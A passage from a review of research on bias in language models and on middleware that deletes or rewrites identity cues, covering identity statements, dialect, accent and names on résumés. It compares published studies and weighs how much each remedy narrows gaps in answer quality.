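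IRG achieved these gains with little change in answer quality. With IRG, Llama got 80.5% of TruthfulQA right, compared with 80.3% when the prompt never mentioned an identity. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy was 49.1% with IRG, compared with 50.1% for prompts with no identity. Its AmbigQA score, which combines correctness and completeness, was 0.260 compared with 0.257, and it refused 94.1% of the harmful requests compared with 93.9%. Claude's average accuracy on TruthfulQA was 97.1% with IRG and 97.0% without it.

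### Bringing the identity back for style

Zhang and colleagues tested the third stage by asking for answers suited to a high school student and to someone with a PhD. They measured PB and the difference in reading level between the two answers, in US school grades. When the prompt only mentioned the user's education, the reading level hardly changed except on TruthfulQA. An instruction to adapt the style changed it more, but raised PB on TruthfulQA and AmbigQA. IRG adapted the style and kept PB low, as expected, because the model had produced its answer before it received the identity.

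The adaptation was small, though. The differences they plot reach only about 0.6 of a school grade, even between readers whose education differs by many years. Van Koevering and Field got a shift of a third to half a grade just by making requests more hesitant. Education is also only a rough guide to what someone wants to read. A physicist with a PhD may want a tax form explained in plain words, and can ask for that without mentioning the degree.

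### How much of the gap is noise

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same test can give different scores. Researchers therefore need a noise floor, the amount that scores vary when nothing relevant has changed. Zhang and colleagues don't give one, and their results come from a single run with one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices.

Claude's PB of 0.589 points on 790 questions means that a typical identity's score was fewer than five questions from the mean, and IRG reduced that to about one question. A single run isn't enough to tell whether a five-question difference reflects the user's identity or chance.

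IRG might also lower PB even if identity had no effect. Before the deletion, 18 identities produce 18 different prompts, and the answers to each have their own random variation. After it, most of the prompts are identical. If the seed restarts for each identity, an open model should answer these identically, and PB should fall close to zero whatever caused the original differences. A large percentage reduction in PB therefore isn't evidence that the original gap was a bias.

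Repeating the test without an identity is an easy way to estimate the noise. Vijjini and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 three times on general-knowledge questions and got an accuracy of 69.59%, give or take 2.4 points. Scores for 12 of their 31 identities fell outside that range, so the other 19 could have differed by chance. When Tonneau and colleagues repeated requests to GPT-5.2, the variation between runs was 5 to 18 times smaller than the differences between kinds of cue, so noise clearly doesn't explain their main result.

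Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal every source of variation, because any added sentence can change an answer. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models irrelevant details, such as a name or "Your favorite color is green", before 27 sets of questions. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 points. These details described the model, not the user, but the result suggests a useful control for IRG. If scores vary as much between users who like green and users who like red as they do between Hindus and Christians, religion probably isn't the cause.

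*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) shows that such a control can change the conclusion completely. The study used complaints from US customers of banks and other financial services. Two language models each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest people of different ages, places, education and social status. A third model, Jev, then gave probabilities for three outcomes: no action, a non-monetary remedy or money. Priest measured the distance between two sets of probabilities on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

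When Jev scored the same text twice, the average distance between the two results was 0.021. Reversing the order of the three options raised it to 0.058. Two rewrites of the complaint were 0.092 apart when they were meant to suggest different kinds of people and 0.091 apart when they were meant to suggest the same kind, so nearly all of the difference came from the rewording rather than the kind of person it suggested. Without the same-kind comparison, the 0.092 could be mistaken for strong evidence of bias, because it is more than four times the distance between repeats.

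### Deleting a sentence that the researchers added

The researchers put a sentence such as "I am a Hindu" in front of a benchmark question. IRG deletes that sentence, which leaves essentially the original question, and the model then scores about as well as it did without the stated identity. The close match is evidence that IRG removes the added sentence and rarely damages the rest. It is weak evidence of how well IRG handles messages in which the identity is part of the sentence, as in "How big a van do I need to move 40 folding tables from my mosque?"

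The check against human judgment has the same weakness. Two of the paper's authors examined 500 rewritten TruthfulQA queries and found that 494 (98.8%) kept everything essential and removed what was irrelevant. The queries paired general-knowledge questions with arbitrary identities, so the stated identity almost never mattered. A program that always deleted that statement and changed nothing else would probably have scored about as well. A better test of the relevance check would include many questions in which the identity does matter and use judges who hadn't designed the method.

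Zhang and colleagues also tried three openings that real users had written: "I am interning at a company", "I was born in 1985" and "As a father". The birth year changed Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 2.07 points compared with no opening, and IRG reduced this difference to 0.08. The recognizer evidently handles less standard phrasing. But the researchers again attached the openings to unrelated benchmark questions, and for the birth year the plain prompt instruction reduced the difference slightly more, to 0.05.

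The paper does not cover identity that a model might infer from writing style, earlier conversation or preferences. It also excludes opinions and recommendations, where a good answer may depend on the person. IRG does not change the grammar of a question written in African American English. The largest losses in the previous section came from dialect and detailed biographies, while IRG's tests mostly involve gaps of about a point or less.

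### Keeping what the writer means to say

Privacy researchers also have to choose which personal details to keep. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents IntentAnony, software that edits online posts so that strangers can't work out the author's age, home or job. IntentAnony keeps the details the writer means to convey, whereas IRG keeps those the answer needs.

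IntentAnony first has a language model identify the writer's purposes, such as expressing an opinion, sharing information or showing professional skill. For each personal attribute, the model then lists the words that reveal it and decides how much of the attribute may remain visible given those purposes. Finally, it edits only the listed words. The definitions of the visibility levels need to be corrected before anyone reuses them, because the paper defines the lowest level as minimal editing, while its instruction to the model defines the same level as fully general.

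One of the posts is by a 62-year-old engineer in Oslo who describes weekend outings with his wife. IntentAnony changed "Oslo" to "the city", "Frogner Park" to "a local park", and "brown cheese", a Norwegian speciality, to "our favorite cheese". It kept the picnic and the jokes. IRG's recognizer looks for terms such as "senior citizen" and would probably have missed the reference to brown cheese.

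Identity-blind middleware could use this search for indirect clues, but it should decide which details to keep by whether the chatbot needs them to answer, rather than by the writer's purpose. IntentAnony might keep "as a proud Muslim" in the overtime question because the user means to express a religion. It might also blur "Hanover, New Hampshire" into "a small town", even though the answer depends on the location.

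IntentAnony also leaves many attributes easy to guess. On a set of Reddit-style posts by 458 authors, a language model acting as the attacker guessed personal attributes correctly 65.0% of the time from the originals and 35.3% of the time after editing. On a synthetic set, the rate fell from 60.7% to 41.0%. Location became much harder to guess, but the attacker still got gender right in 73% of cases on the first set and 78% on the second. Editing made income no harder to guess on the first set.

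These figures may be optimistic because DeepSeek-V3.2 did both the editing and the guessing. Another attacker might find clues that it misses. Shen and colleagues also removed posts whose purpose was unclear, which made the editing easier.

An earlier method, which repeatedly rewrites a text against a simulated attacker, hid more than IntentAnony on the synthetic set, where the attacker was right 33.4% of the time. But ten human raters who compared the edited posts with the originals judged that it preserved meaning less well, giving it 6.7 out of 10 compared with 7.5 for IntentAnony. The study did not test whether a chatbot still answers a question correctly after the question has been edited.

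## Rewriting dialect, style and accent into standard English

Software can delete a statement such as "I am a Hindu", but to remove dialect it has to paraphrase the whole message, because dialect affects grammar and idioms throughout. In published tests, such paraphrases usually helped models that understood the dialect poorly. A model that already handles the dialect well has little to gain, and the paraphrase may change the meaning of the question.

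### From dialect to a standard question

A layer that rewrites dialect has to identify the variety, translate the message, check that the meaning is unchanged, and pass the result to the model that answers. Suppose a user writes in African American English (AAE), "My husband be working with paint stripper in the garage. Is that bad for him?" In AAE, "he be working" means that he works habitually, while "he is working" means that he is working now. A correct translation is "My husband often works with paint stripper in the garage", and a good answer would cover the effects of breathing the fumes regularly.

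A translator that treats the habitual "be" as a mistake writes "My husband is working with paint stripper in the garage", which loses the meaning that he does this regularly. The chatbot may then tell the user to open the garage door and leave out the long-term risk. The wrong translation is fluent English, so a grammar check would not catch it, and the user never sees it. Lin and colleagues list a similar phrase from their AAE maths problems, "half as much as he be runnin'", among the wordings that can make a model misread a quantity. If "be" becomes "is", the calculation starts from today's run instead of the usual distance.

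Identifying the user's dialect matters because the same words can need different translations. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues, 2025) gives its translator a short description of each dialect. According to the description of Indian English, speakers use the present continuous for habitual actions. An Indian user who writes "he is working" may therefore mean what an AAE speaker means by "he be working".

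A dialect word can also look like an unrelated standard one. In northern Greek dialects, the article "o" becomes "u", which resembles the standard word for "neither". A language model with a simple prompt turned the proverb "God and the neighbour" into "Neither God nor the neighbour". *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (Dimakis, Pavlopoulos and Anastasopoulos, 2025) avoided this by applying 14 spelling rules before passing the text to the model. Three Greek speakers rated how well GPT-4o preserved the meaning of the proverbs, giving it 4.62 out of 5 with the rules and 4.26 without them. Most of the remaining failures involved dialect words with no related word in standard Greek, which the model had to guess from context.

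Dimakis and colleagues also noticed that language models treat dialect as a sign of informality and overcorrect, producing very formal text unless prompted to keep the original style. In a chatbot, this could make a casual question stiff and change the tone of the reply.

### A test on privacy policies

The most direct test of translating before answering is Klisura and colleagues' work on questions about privacy policies. Their system uses a language model in two roles, a dialect agent and a privacy agent. The dialect agent translates the user's question into standard American English. The privacy agent receives the translation and a passage from the policy, and gives an answer with a short explanation. The dialect agent then checks that answer against the original question. If it rejects the answer, it gives a reason and the privacy agent answers again, for at most two rounds.

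The questions came from two existing datasets. In PrivacyQA, the model decides whether a passage answers the question, and in PolicyQA it extracts a short answer from the passage. Both use F1, a score that falls when the model includes wrong material or misses right material. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts without worked examples. The largest gap is the difference between the best and worst scores among standard American, rural African American, Jamaican, Aboriginal, Welsh and south-west England English.

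| Model and dataset | Standard English, model alone | Standard English, two agents | Rural AAE, model alone | Rural AAE, two agents | Largest gap, model alone | Largest gap, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, PrivacyQA | 39.4 | 60.1 | 34.4 | 58.8 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PrivacyQA | 46.9 | 54.9 | 34.9 | 52.7 | 14.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, PrivacyQA | 53.2 | 58.2 | 51.0 | 57.9 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
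| GPT-4o-mini, PolicyQA | 35.2 | 46.4 | 34.3 | 44.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PolicyQA | 31.0 | 38.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 7.9 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, PolicyQA | 45.5 | 45.1 | 43.6 | 48.0 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The gap narrowed in every row, though only barely in the last. But standard English scores usually rose too, even though those questions need no translation. On PrivacyQA, GPT-4o-mini gained 24 points in rural AAE and 21 in standard English, so most of its improvement must have another cause, perhaps the second look at each answer. Llama gained 18 points in AAE and 8 in standard English, so translation may explain more of its improvement.

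The narrowing is less impressive for two reasons. Klisura and colleagues tested 50 varieties and featured the five on which the models had done worst, which probably exaggerates the original gaps a little. The two-agent system also widened DeepSeek-R1's PrivacyQA gap from 6.4 to 7.3 points when the prompt included worked examples, because the model's standard English score fell while its AAE score rose.

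Checking the answer against the original question corrected more errors than it introduced. On PrivacyQA, without worked examples, the dialect agent overturned 23% of the privacy agent's first answers. Of those changes, 63% corrected an error and 24% introduced one, so for every 100 answers, the check corrected about 15 and made five or six wrong.

Klisura and colleagues told the system which dialect each question was in, but a real chatbot would have to work it out. This may not be a serious obstacle, because when they withheld both the description and the name of the dialect, the average score for first answers fell from 57.7 to 52.1, but the score after the check fell only from 59.7 to 58.9.

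The dialect questions are a bigger weakness. The program Multi-VALUE produced them by applying grammar rules to standard English, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing some of them, such as "what information it is access to that collaborators ?" The dialect agent was therefore partly undoing Multi-VALUE's edits. Real AAE is harder for models, since Lin and colleagues found that rewrites by AAE speakers did more harm than grammar inserted by rule.

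Klisura and colleagues read more than 500 of the translations and found no invented content. But one example in their paper translates "It is access to my information?" as "Who is going to have access to my information?" In AAE, "it is" can mean "there is", so a closer translation would be "Is there access to my information?" A policy that says employees and contractors may see the data answers both questions, but one that says only "access is restricted" doesn't answer who will have access.

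The system also retains some identity information. Its dialect agent has access to the user's dialect, and when it flags a problem with an answer, its feedback reveals to the privacy agent that the user wrote in a dialect. That may be harmless when the task is to find a sentence in a policy, but it could bring bias back in open conversation, since Kondapally and colleagues found that models judged AAE tweets more harshly when the prompt named the dialect.

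### Reasoning problems written by AAE speakers

Lin and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which AAE speakers wrote the AAE versions of the problems and the model was told to restate each problem in standard English before solving it. Restating recovered only part of the drop in scores on the AAE versions, and it also generally raised scores on problems that were already in standard English. As with the privacy questions, part of the benefit therefore has nothing to do with dialect, and a model may do better because it goes over a problem before solving it. Restating also made the replies longer, so AAE speakers could, as Lin and colleagues point out, pay more for the service and still get worse answers.

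This was a weak form of the remedy, because the model that answered could still see the original AAE. Christian and Mazor found that redacting a case helped only when a fresh copy of the model answered without seeing the original, and the same may be true of dialect. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Klisura and colleagues tested the obvious middleware design, in which one model translates what AAE speakers actually wrote and a second model sees only the translation. Both studies also measure only correctness, so they don't show whether translation would make refusals more equal.

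### When translating is worth the risk

For *ViDia2Std*, Ta, Dinh and Nguyen (2026) collected more than 13,000 dialect comments from Facebook, covering all 63 provinces of Vietnam. Native speakers corrected the typing errors and rewrote each comment in standard Vietnamese, and the researchers trained models to do the same. One comment means "My wife doesn't know you". Claude Sonnet 4 translated the dialect original into English as "I don't know what you're saying", but translated the standard version correctly.

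Ta and colleagues then ran a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral, on 1,603 comments before and after rewriting them. Accuracy rose from 51% to 62%. Rewriting corrected 265 wrong labels and made 80 correct ones wrong. Among positive comments, however, it corrected only 12 labels and made 28 wrong.

Ta and colleagues suggest that positive expressions in dialect may be more complex or ambiguous. Another explanation is that the classifier overused the positive label before the rewriting, when only 32% of its positive labels were correct. Some of those must have been correct by chance. After the rewriting, it labeled fewer comments positive, and 44% of those labels were correct. Some of the 28 losses may therefore be comments that it had previously labeled correctly by chance. The reference labels came from two language models, which adds some error.

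Rewriting helped weak systems more than strong ones. Ta and colleagues had six systems translate 600 comments into English, with and without first rewriting them in standard Vietnamese, and a language model judged whether each translation was acceptable. The extra step improved 88 translations and worsened 22 for Microsoft's translator, which was the worst at handling dialect. It improved 78 and worsened 47 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was the best.

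The researchers read all 252 translations that had got worse. In 44 of them, the rewriting had changed the meaning. In the other 208, the standard Vietnamese was sound, and either the translation system translated it badly or the judge was inconsistent.

Translating African American English (AAE) into standard English can help a strong chatbot only slightly. On Yang's revised version of Lin and colleagues' problems, GPT-5.5 scored only about 3 points lower in AAE than in standard English, so even a perfect translation would recover about 3 correct answers in 100. A translator that spoiled 3 questions in 100 would cancel the gain. The Vietnamese rewriting spoiled 5% of the sentiment labels, which would be too many, but it caused only 44 bad changes of meaning in 3,600 English translations, an acceptable rate of about 1%. An AAE translator's error rate could be above or below 3%, so a developer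 would have to measure it on messages from real users. The case for translating is much stronger for a dialect that the chatbot barely understands.

### How well a rewrite hides the writer

A rewrite can preserve the meaning and still reveal where the writer comes from. Barker and Kazakov (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in Text Classification via Prompt-Based Text Transformation*, measured this with 10,000 Tripadvisor reviews of Disneyland parks by people from ten countries. First, software removed named entities such as people and places. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each review in four styles. For every version, the researchers trained one classifier to predict the reviewer's country and another to predict the star rating, to check whether the meaning was preserved.

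| Version of the review | Country guessed correctly (%) | Star rating guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.5 | 56.3 |
| Names removed | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| Simple English | 39.2 | 57.9 |
| Formal English | 36.9 | 57.8 |
| British English | 35.6 | 56.8 |
| Neutral English | 32.9 | 56.6 |

The neutral version still revealed something about the writer's country, since guesses based on it were right more often than the 25% achieved by always choosing the most common country. Removing names did little to hide the country. Making everyone sound British worked almost as well as asking for neutral English, because writers are harder to tell apart when they all sound alike. "Queue" appeared in about 13% of the original British reviews and 1% of the American ones. After simplification, it appeared in about 1% and 0.1%.

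The topics of the reviews were harder to disguise. The name-removal software missed "Matterhorn", a ride at the California park, and the word became a more useful clue after the rewriting, presumably because people tend to visit the park nearest home.

The unchanged star ratings are weak evidence that the rewrites kept the original meaning. "It was awesome. Excited to return" has the same rating as "The park was awesome and we can not wait to go back", but a rewrite that drops a date or a dose from a medical question could pass the same sort of check. The rewrites were also limited to 50 tokens, while the originals ran to as many as 100 words, and shortening a text removes clues whatever the style. Rewriting into simple English under the same limit already accounts for more than half of the fall from 47.5% to 32.9%.

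Dimakis and colleagues saw a similar drop with their Greek proverbs. Rewriting them in standard Greek lowered the best classifier's F1 score for guessing the region of origin from 0.33 to 0.13. Some of the classifier's strongest clues had been regional spellings of the word for "and". Neither this study nor Barker and Kazakov's tested whether a model treats people more equally once their origins are harder to guess.

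### What fillers and punctuation convey

Tidying a message can remove meaning even when every content word stays. If someone dictates "I took, um, four? of the tablets", a cleaned-up version reads "I took four of the tablets". The original suggests the person isn't sure how many they took, which a chatbot giving overdose advice would need to know.

In *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (October 2026), Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam measured this kind of loss in telephone conversations, meetings and call-centre dialogues. They trained models to identify what each utterance does, such as asking a question, agreeing, or showing that the listener is following ("uh-huh"). They then cleaned the transcripts by removing fillers and punctuation, putting everything in lower case and expanding colloquial spellings. Every neural model did worse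 on all three collections in each of five training runs. On the meetings, the score of one model, RoBERTa, fell from 0.593 to 0.550 when they removed only the fillers, and to 0.485 with the full cleaning.

The damage depended on which words counted as fillers. The original list included "mhm" and "uh-huh", and deleting those from the call-centre dialogues left 38 of 50 listener responses empty. When Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam removed only "um", "uh" and "erm", the loss on those dialogues almost disappeared, but all six models they tested still did worse on the meetings. In the telephone conversations, removing fillers alone sometimes helped.

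Expanding colloquial spellings had little effect, but this offers only limited support for dialect rewriting. Only the call-centre dialogues tested it, because the telephone and meeting transcripts contained none of the listed spellings. The models also only labelled utterances, so whether a chatbot gives worse advice without an "um" remains unknown. Since hesitation is common in every variety of English, there is little reason for a layer that rewrites dialect to risk removing it.

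### Accent in speech

Transcription removes a speaker's accent but does not convert African American English (AAE) into standard English. It also introduces errors, and according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), major speech-to-text systems make far more of them for Black speakers than for white speakers.

The way a product processes audio can greatly affect how accurately it recognizes some accents. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) tested speech recognition for British financial voice assistants by measuring the word error rate, roughly the share of words the software gets wrong. For Scottish speakers, one model had an error rate of 11.4% when it processed complete recordings, about the same as for other accents. When it processed the audio in chunks, which lets an assistant respond sooner, the rate was 22.2% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else. A rewriting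 layer that receives the transcript cannot reliably recover words the recognizer got wrong, and it may hide the errors in fluent sentences.

Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 and dispute the assumption that accuracy gaps between accents shrink steadily as systems improve. Recognition errors can matter outside chatbots too, including in hiring. *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection* (2025) notes that software for scoring video interviews uses speech recognition transcripts as its input, so a candidate could lose marks for words the recognizer got wrong.

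Models that take audio directly do not need a transcript, but their accuracy still varies with accent. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken questions correctly for speakers with a General American accent, 91.2% for speakers of Indian English and 88.1% for speakers with a Mandarin accent. For the same groups, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 94.6%, 92.5% and 89.8%.

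The evidence on the quality of advice is less clear. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) used a language model as a judge to compare replies to speakers with six accents. The judge rated LFM2-Audio's replies most helpful for Southern British speakers and least helpful for Eastern European ones, a difference of 0.59 points. For Qwen3-Omni, the largest difference was only 0.14 points. The replies were about equally respectful to everyone. When the judge instead picked the best and worst replies from a group, no accent did significantly better or worse than mainstream American English.

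Accent also affects how models grade people. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a University of Washington study of interviews and tests in which models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even though everyone read the same script. The models must have been reacting to the voices or to words they misheard. Accurate transcripts would have been identical, so a model that scored only those could not have penalized accent. Scoring transcripts would suit a job interview, where the content of the answers matters, but a test of spoken English may need to assess pronunciation, which a transcript leaves out.

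## What name audits show about employers and models

In a name audit, researchers send out matched applications or prompts and assign the names at random, changing nothing else. The groups therefore have the same qualifications on average. If one group gets clearly better results, the cause must be the name or something the name suggests.

Large audits of US employers have found that distinctively Black names reduce an applicant's chances, by much more at some companies than at others. In language models, the effects of names are mostly small, and studies differ on who benefits. Deleting a name can remove at most the name's effect, so for many models the average benefit is small.

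### Audits of US employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés in 2001 and 2002. They used Massachusetts birth records to find names that were much more common among either Black or White babies. They then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names, such as Jerome, that many people didn't associate with the expected race. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés. One résumé in each pair had a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other had a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh.

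Of the 4,870 résumés, those with White names got callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, a rise small enough to be due to chance.

Four résumés are too few to show whether a particular employer discriminates. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) therefore sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies, aiming to send each company 1,000, spread over entry-level jobs in 125 counties. Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. This 2.1-point gap was smaller than the 3.2-point gap in the earlier audit, and much smaller in relative terms because these companies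 contacted far more applicants of both races.

Discrimination was concentrated in some companies, with the worst fifth accounting for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly flag only about one of the 23.

The average gap between men and women was close to zero only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Across companies, the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Hiding an applicant's sex might stop both kinds of favouritism, a benefit that would be missed by looking only at the average.

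### What a name suggests besides race

Random assignment shows that the names caused the gap, but not what employers inferred from them. "Lakisha" may suggest a poorer family as well as a Black applicant, and many names also suggest an applicant's approximate age. Age probably doesn't explain the racial gap, because both audits used Black and White names from the same birth years, 1974 to 1979.

Social class is harder to rule out. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) drew on five surveys, each with between 1,004 and 5,631 participants, and concluded that these names signal class as well as race. Earlier researchers thought the names probably signal only race, a view Crabtree and colleagues attribute to Bertrand and Mullainathan and to the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt.

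Bertrand and Mullainathan had two replies to the objection that employers were reacting to class rather than race. They compared each name's callback rate with the education of the mothers who gave that name, and found little relationship. They also randomized the applicants' addresses. A better neighbourhood raised callbacks, but no more for Black names than for White ones. If employers had been penalizing Black applicants because their names suggested poverty, a good address should have helped those applicants more.

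The first reply has a weakness, because employers respond to the class they imagine, which may not match the mothers' real education. Kline and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing first names within the same race and sex. If class mattered much, some Black names should have done better than others, but Kline and colleagues found no statistically detectable differences. Their audit used about 1,100 applications per first name, so it could have missed differences of around a percentage point, half the racial gap.

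Together, the replies make it unlikely that class differences among Black names produced most of the gap, but they can't rule out that employers assume any Black applicant is poorer or less productive. The distinction hardly matters for middleware, because deleting a name removes everything it suggests about the person.

The results of a name audit depend on how strongly the names signal race. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that people are less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as Black than DaShawn and Tanisha. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose names like Jalen and Nia. An audit that used only those two names might find little discrimination because employers didn't notice the cue. For the same reason, deleting names would probably help someone named DaShawn more than someone named Jalen.

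Models, too, often fail to infer race from names. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified users with Black names as Black in 8.6% to 35.6% of prompts, depending on which of three published lists the names came from. For Llama 3.1 8B, the range was 4.7% to 11.2%. This may help explain why names made so little difference to the average advice these models gave Black and White users.

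### Names in ordinary chats

Eloundou and colleagues found that users' names made no significant difference to the quality of ChatGPT's answers. They also checked the answers for harmful stereotypes, using 1.1 million prompts from real users, sorted into 66 tasks such as writing a story or debugging code. For each prompt, they generated answers under names typical of different groups. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether the difference between two answers fitted a harmful stereotype, without showing it which name had produced which answer.

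In one example, a user asks for 5 projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a woman gets the education projects and a man the engineering ones, the pair may count as a harmful stereotype. But a chatbot that chose between the two meanings by tossing a coin would also produce such pairs a quarter of the time, and the reverse just as often. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

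$$H = F - R$$

Here $F$ is the share of pairs that fit the stereotype, $R$ is the share that fit its reverse, and $H$ is the net rate. For the coin-tossing chatbot, $H$ is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

For gender, the net rate on random chats was below 0.1% for all six OpenAI models tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. The rate was higher in open-ended tasks. It exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender ones, but the judge's ratings of them matched human ratings less closely. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names.

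On random chats, deleting the name could prevent a net harmful gender stereotype in fewer than one answer in 1,000. Developers had already removed much of the bias by other means. The models' gender bias was roughly 3 to 12 times larger before the final stage of training, which rewards preferred answers.

If a developer deletes names, stored memories are a good place to start, because stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's Memory as when it came from Custom Instructions.

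### Names on résumés

Names on a résumé come with other identity cues, so deleting only the names may do less than expected. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They kept the work history, education and skills the same. One version might describe Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her) as "understanding" and a "people manager", and another Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him) as "technical" and a "technical lead".

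Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. Men's versions got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The fairness training written into the senior role didn't reliably narrow the gap.

Keita and colleagues then used 300 of the résumés to separate the effect of the name line, which contains the name, title and pronouns, from that of the gendered descriptions. They gave some men's name lines the women's descriptions, and the reverse. If $N$ is the part of the gap that the name line causes and $D$ is the part that the descriptions cause, the whole gap is

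$$G = N + D.$$

Deleting the name line removes $N$ and should leave a gap of about $D$. The table gives each part as a percentage of the average salary estimate for the women's versions. A positive number means the effect favours men, and a dagger marks an effect that could be due to chance.

| Role and model | Whole gap | From the name line | From the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | −0.41† | 1.03 |
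| Recruiter, DeepSeek | 2.50 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Recruiter, Llama | 3.67 | 1.33 | 2.34 |
| Recruiter, Mistral | 3.67 | 1.19 | 2.48 |
| Senior expert, GPT-4o-mini | 1.29 | −0.19† | 1.49 |
| Senior expert, DeepSeek | 1.96 | 0.45† | 1.51 |
| Senior expert, Llama | 3.67 | 1.99 | 1.68 |
| Senior expert, Mistral | 3.32 | 0.47† | 2.85 |

With DeepSeek as the recruiter, deleting the name line would remove more than half of the gap. With Mistral as the senior expert, it would remove about a seventh at most, and even that could be due to chance. For GPT-4o-mini, the name line slightly favoured women, if it had any effect, so deleting it could widen the gap by removing that small advantage and leaving the descriptions that favour men.

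These are estimates, since Keita and colleagues didn't test résumés with no name line. Software that deleted "Ryan Allen" but left "Mr." and "he/him" would probably achieve less. The researchers also wrote the gendered descriptions themselves, and real résumés may contain weaker ones. But real résumés also contain proxies that can reveal identity after the name is removed.

Differences between racial groups were less consistent. When the models acted as ordinary recruiters, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were statistically significant for GPT-3.5, but none were for Llama. On average, the models ranked Asian versions highest and White and Native American versions lowest. These versions also listed different affiliations, and some listed a language, so the names may not explain the rankings.

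Other audits also disagree about which groups models favour. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. They also cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which models favoured Black and female candidates for interviews by up to 12 percentage points. If a model favours Black applicants, deleting their names makes its treatment more equal but lowers their chances. A developer who expects name deletion to help a particular group should first check which group the model favours.

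### When averages hide individual differences

A name can change the result for an individual applicant even if the model favours no group on average. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, looked for such cases in nearly a million summaries of synthetic résumés. Four models summarized each résumé for a particular job under eight names, one for each combination of gender and four racial groups. Three sentences of each summary gave facts, and the fourth explained how well the applicant suited the job.

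The summaries' average length differed by less than one word between name groups, and the facts stayed largely the same. The larger differences were in a minority of the final sentences. For one applicant to a chief executive job, Llama mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" under a Black man's. A classifier that measures how strongly a text presents someone as taking charge scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90.

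Nghiem and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, a small Google model, rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The raters saw either the original résumé, only the final sentence of a summary, or the whole summary. To measure how often a name could change a decision, the researchers counted how many of the eight versions scored at least 6. If $k$ of them did, the share of pairs with different outcomes is

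$$\frac{k(8-k)}{28},$$

because eight versions form 28 pairs. If four pass and four fail, 16 of the 28 pairs, or 57%, have different outcomes. The table gives the average of this share, along with how often the eight scores were at least two points apart, for summaries that Gemma wrote.

| What the rater saw | Scores 2 or more points apart, GPT-4o-mini (%) | Pairs with different outcomes, GPT-4o-mini (%) | Scores 2 or more points apart, Gemma (%) | Pairs with different outcomes, Gemma (%) |
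|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.4 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| Final sentence only | 14.0 | 8.8 | 20.6 | 10.2 |
| Whole summary | 5.9 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 4.4 |

When the raters saw the original résumés, some racial groups scored consistently higher than others. When they saw only the final sentence, this advantage disappeared or became negligible, but individual scores varied more. The final sentences would therefore have passed a standard audit that compares group averages, even though they made individual results less predictable.

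Almost none of the summaries contained the applicant's name, but the name had affected their wording when the first model wrote them, so hiding names from the rater would have come too late. In a hiring system with several models, software has to delete the name before the first model reads the résumé.

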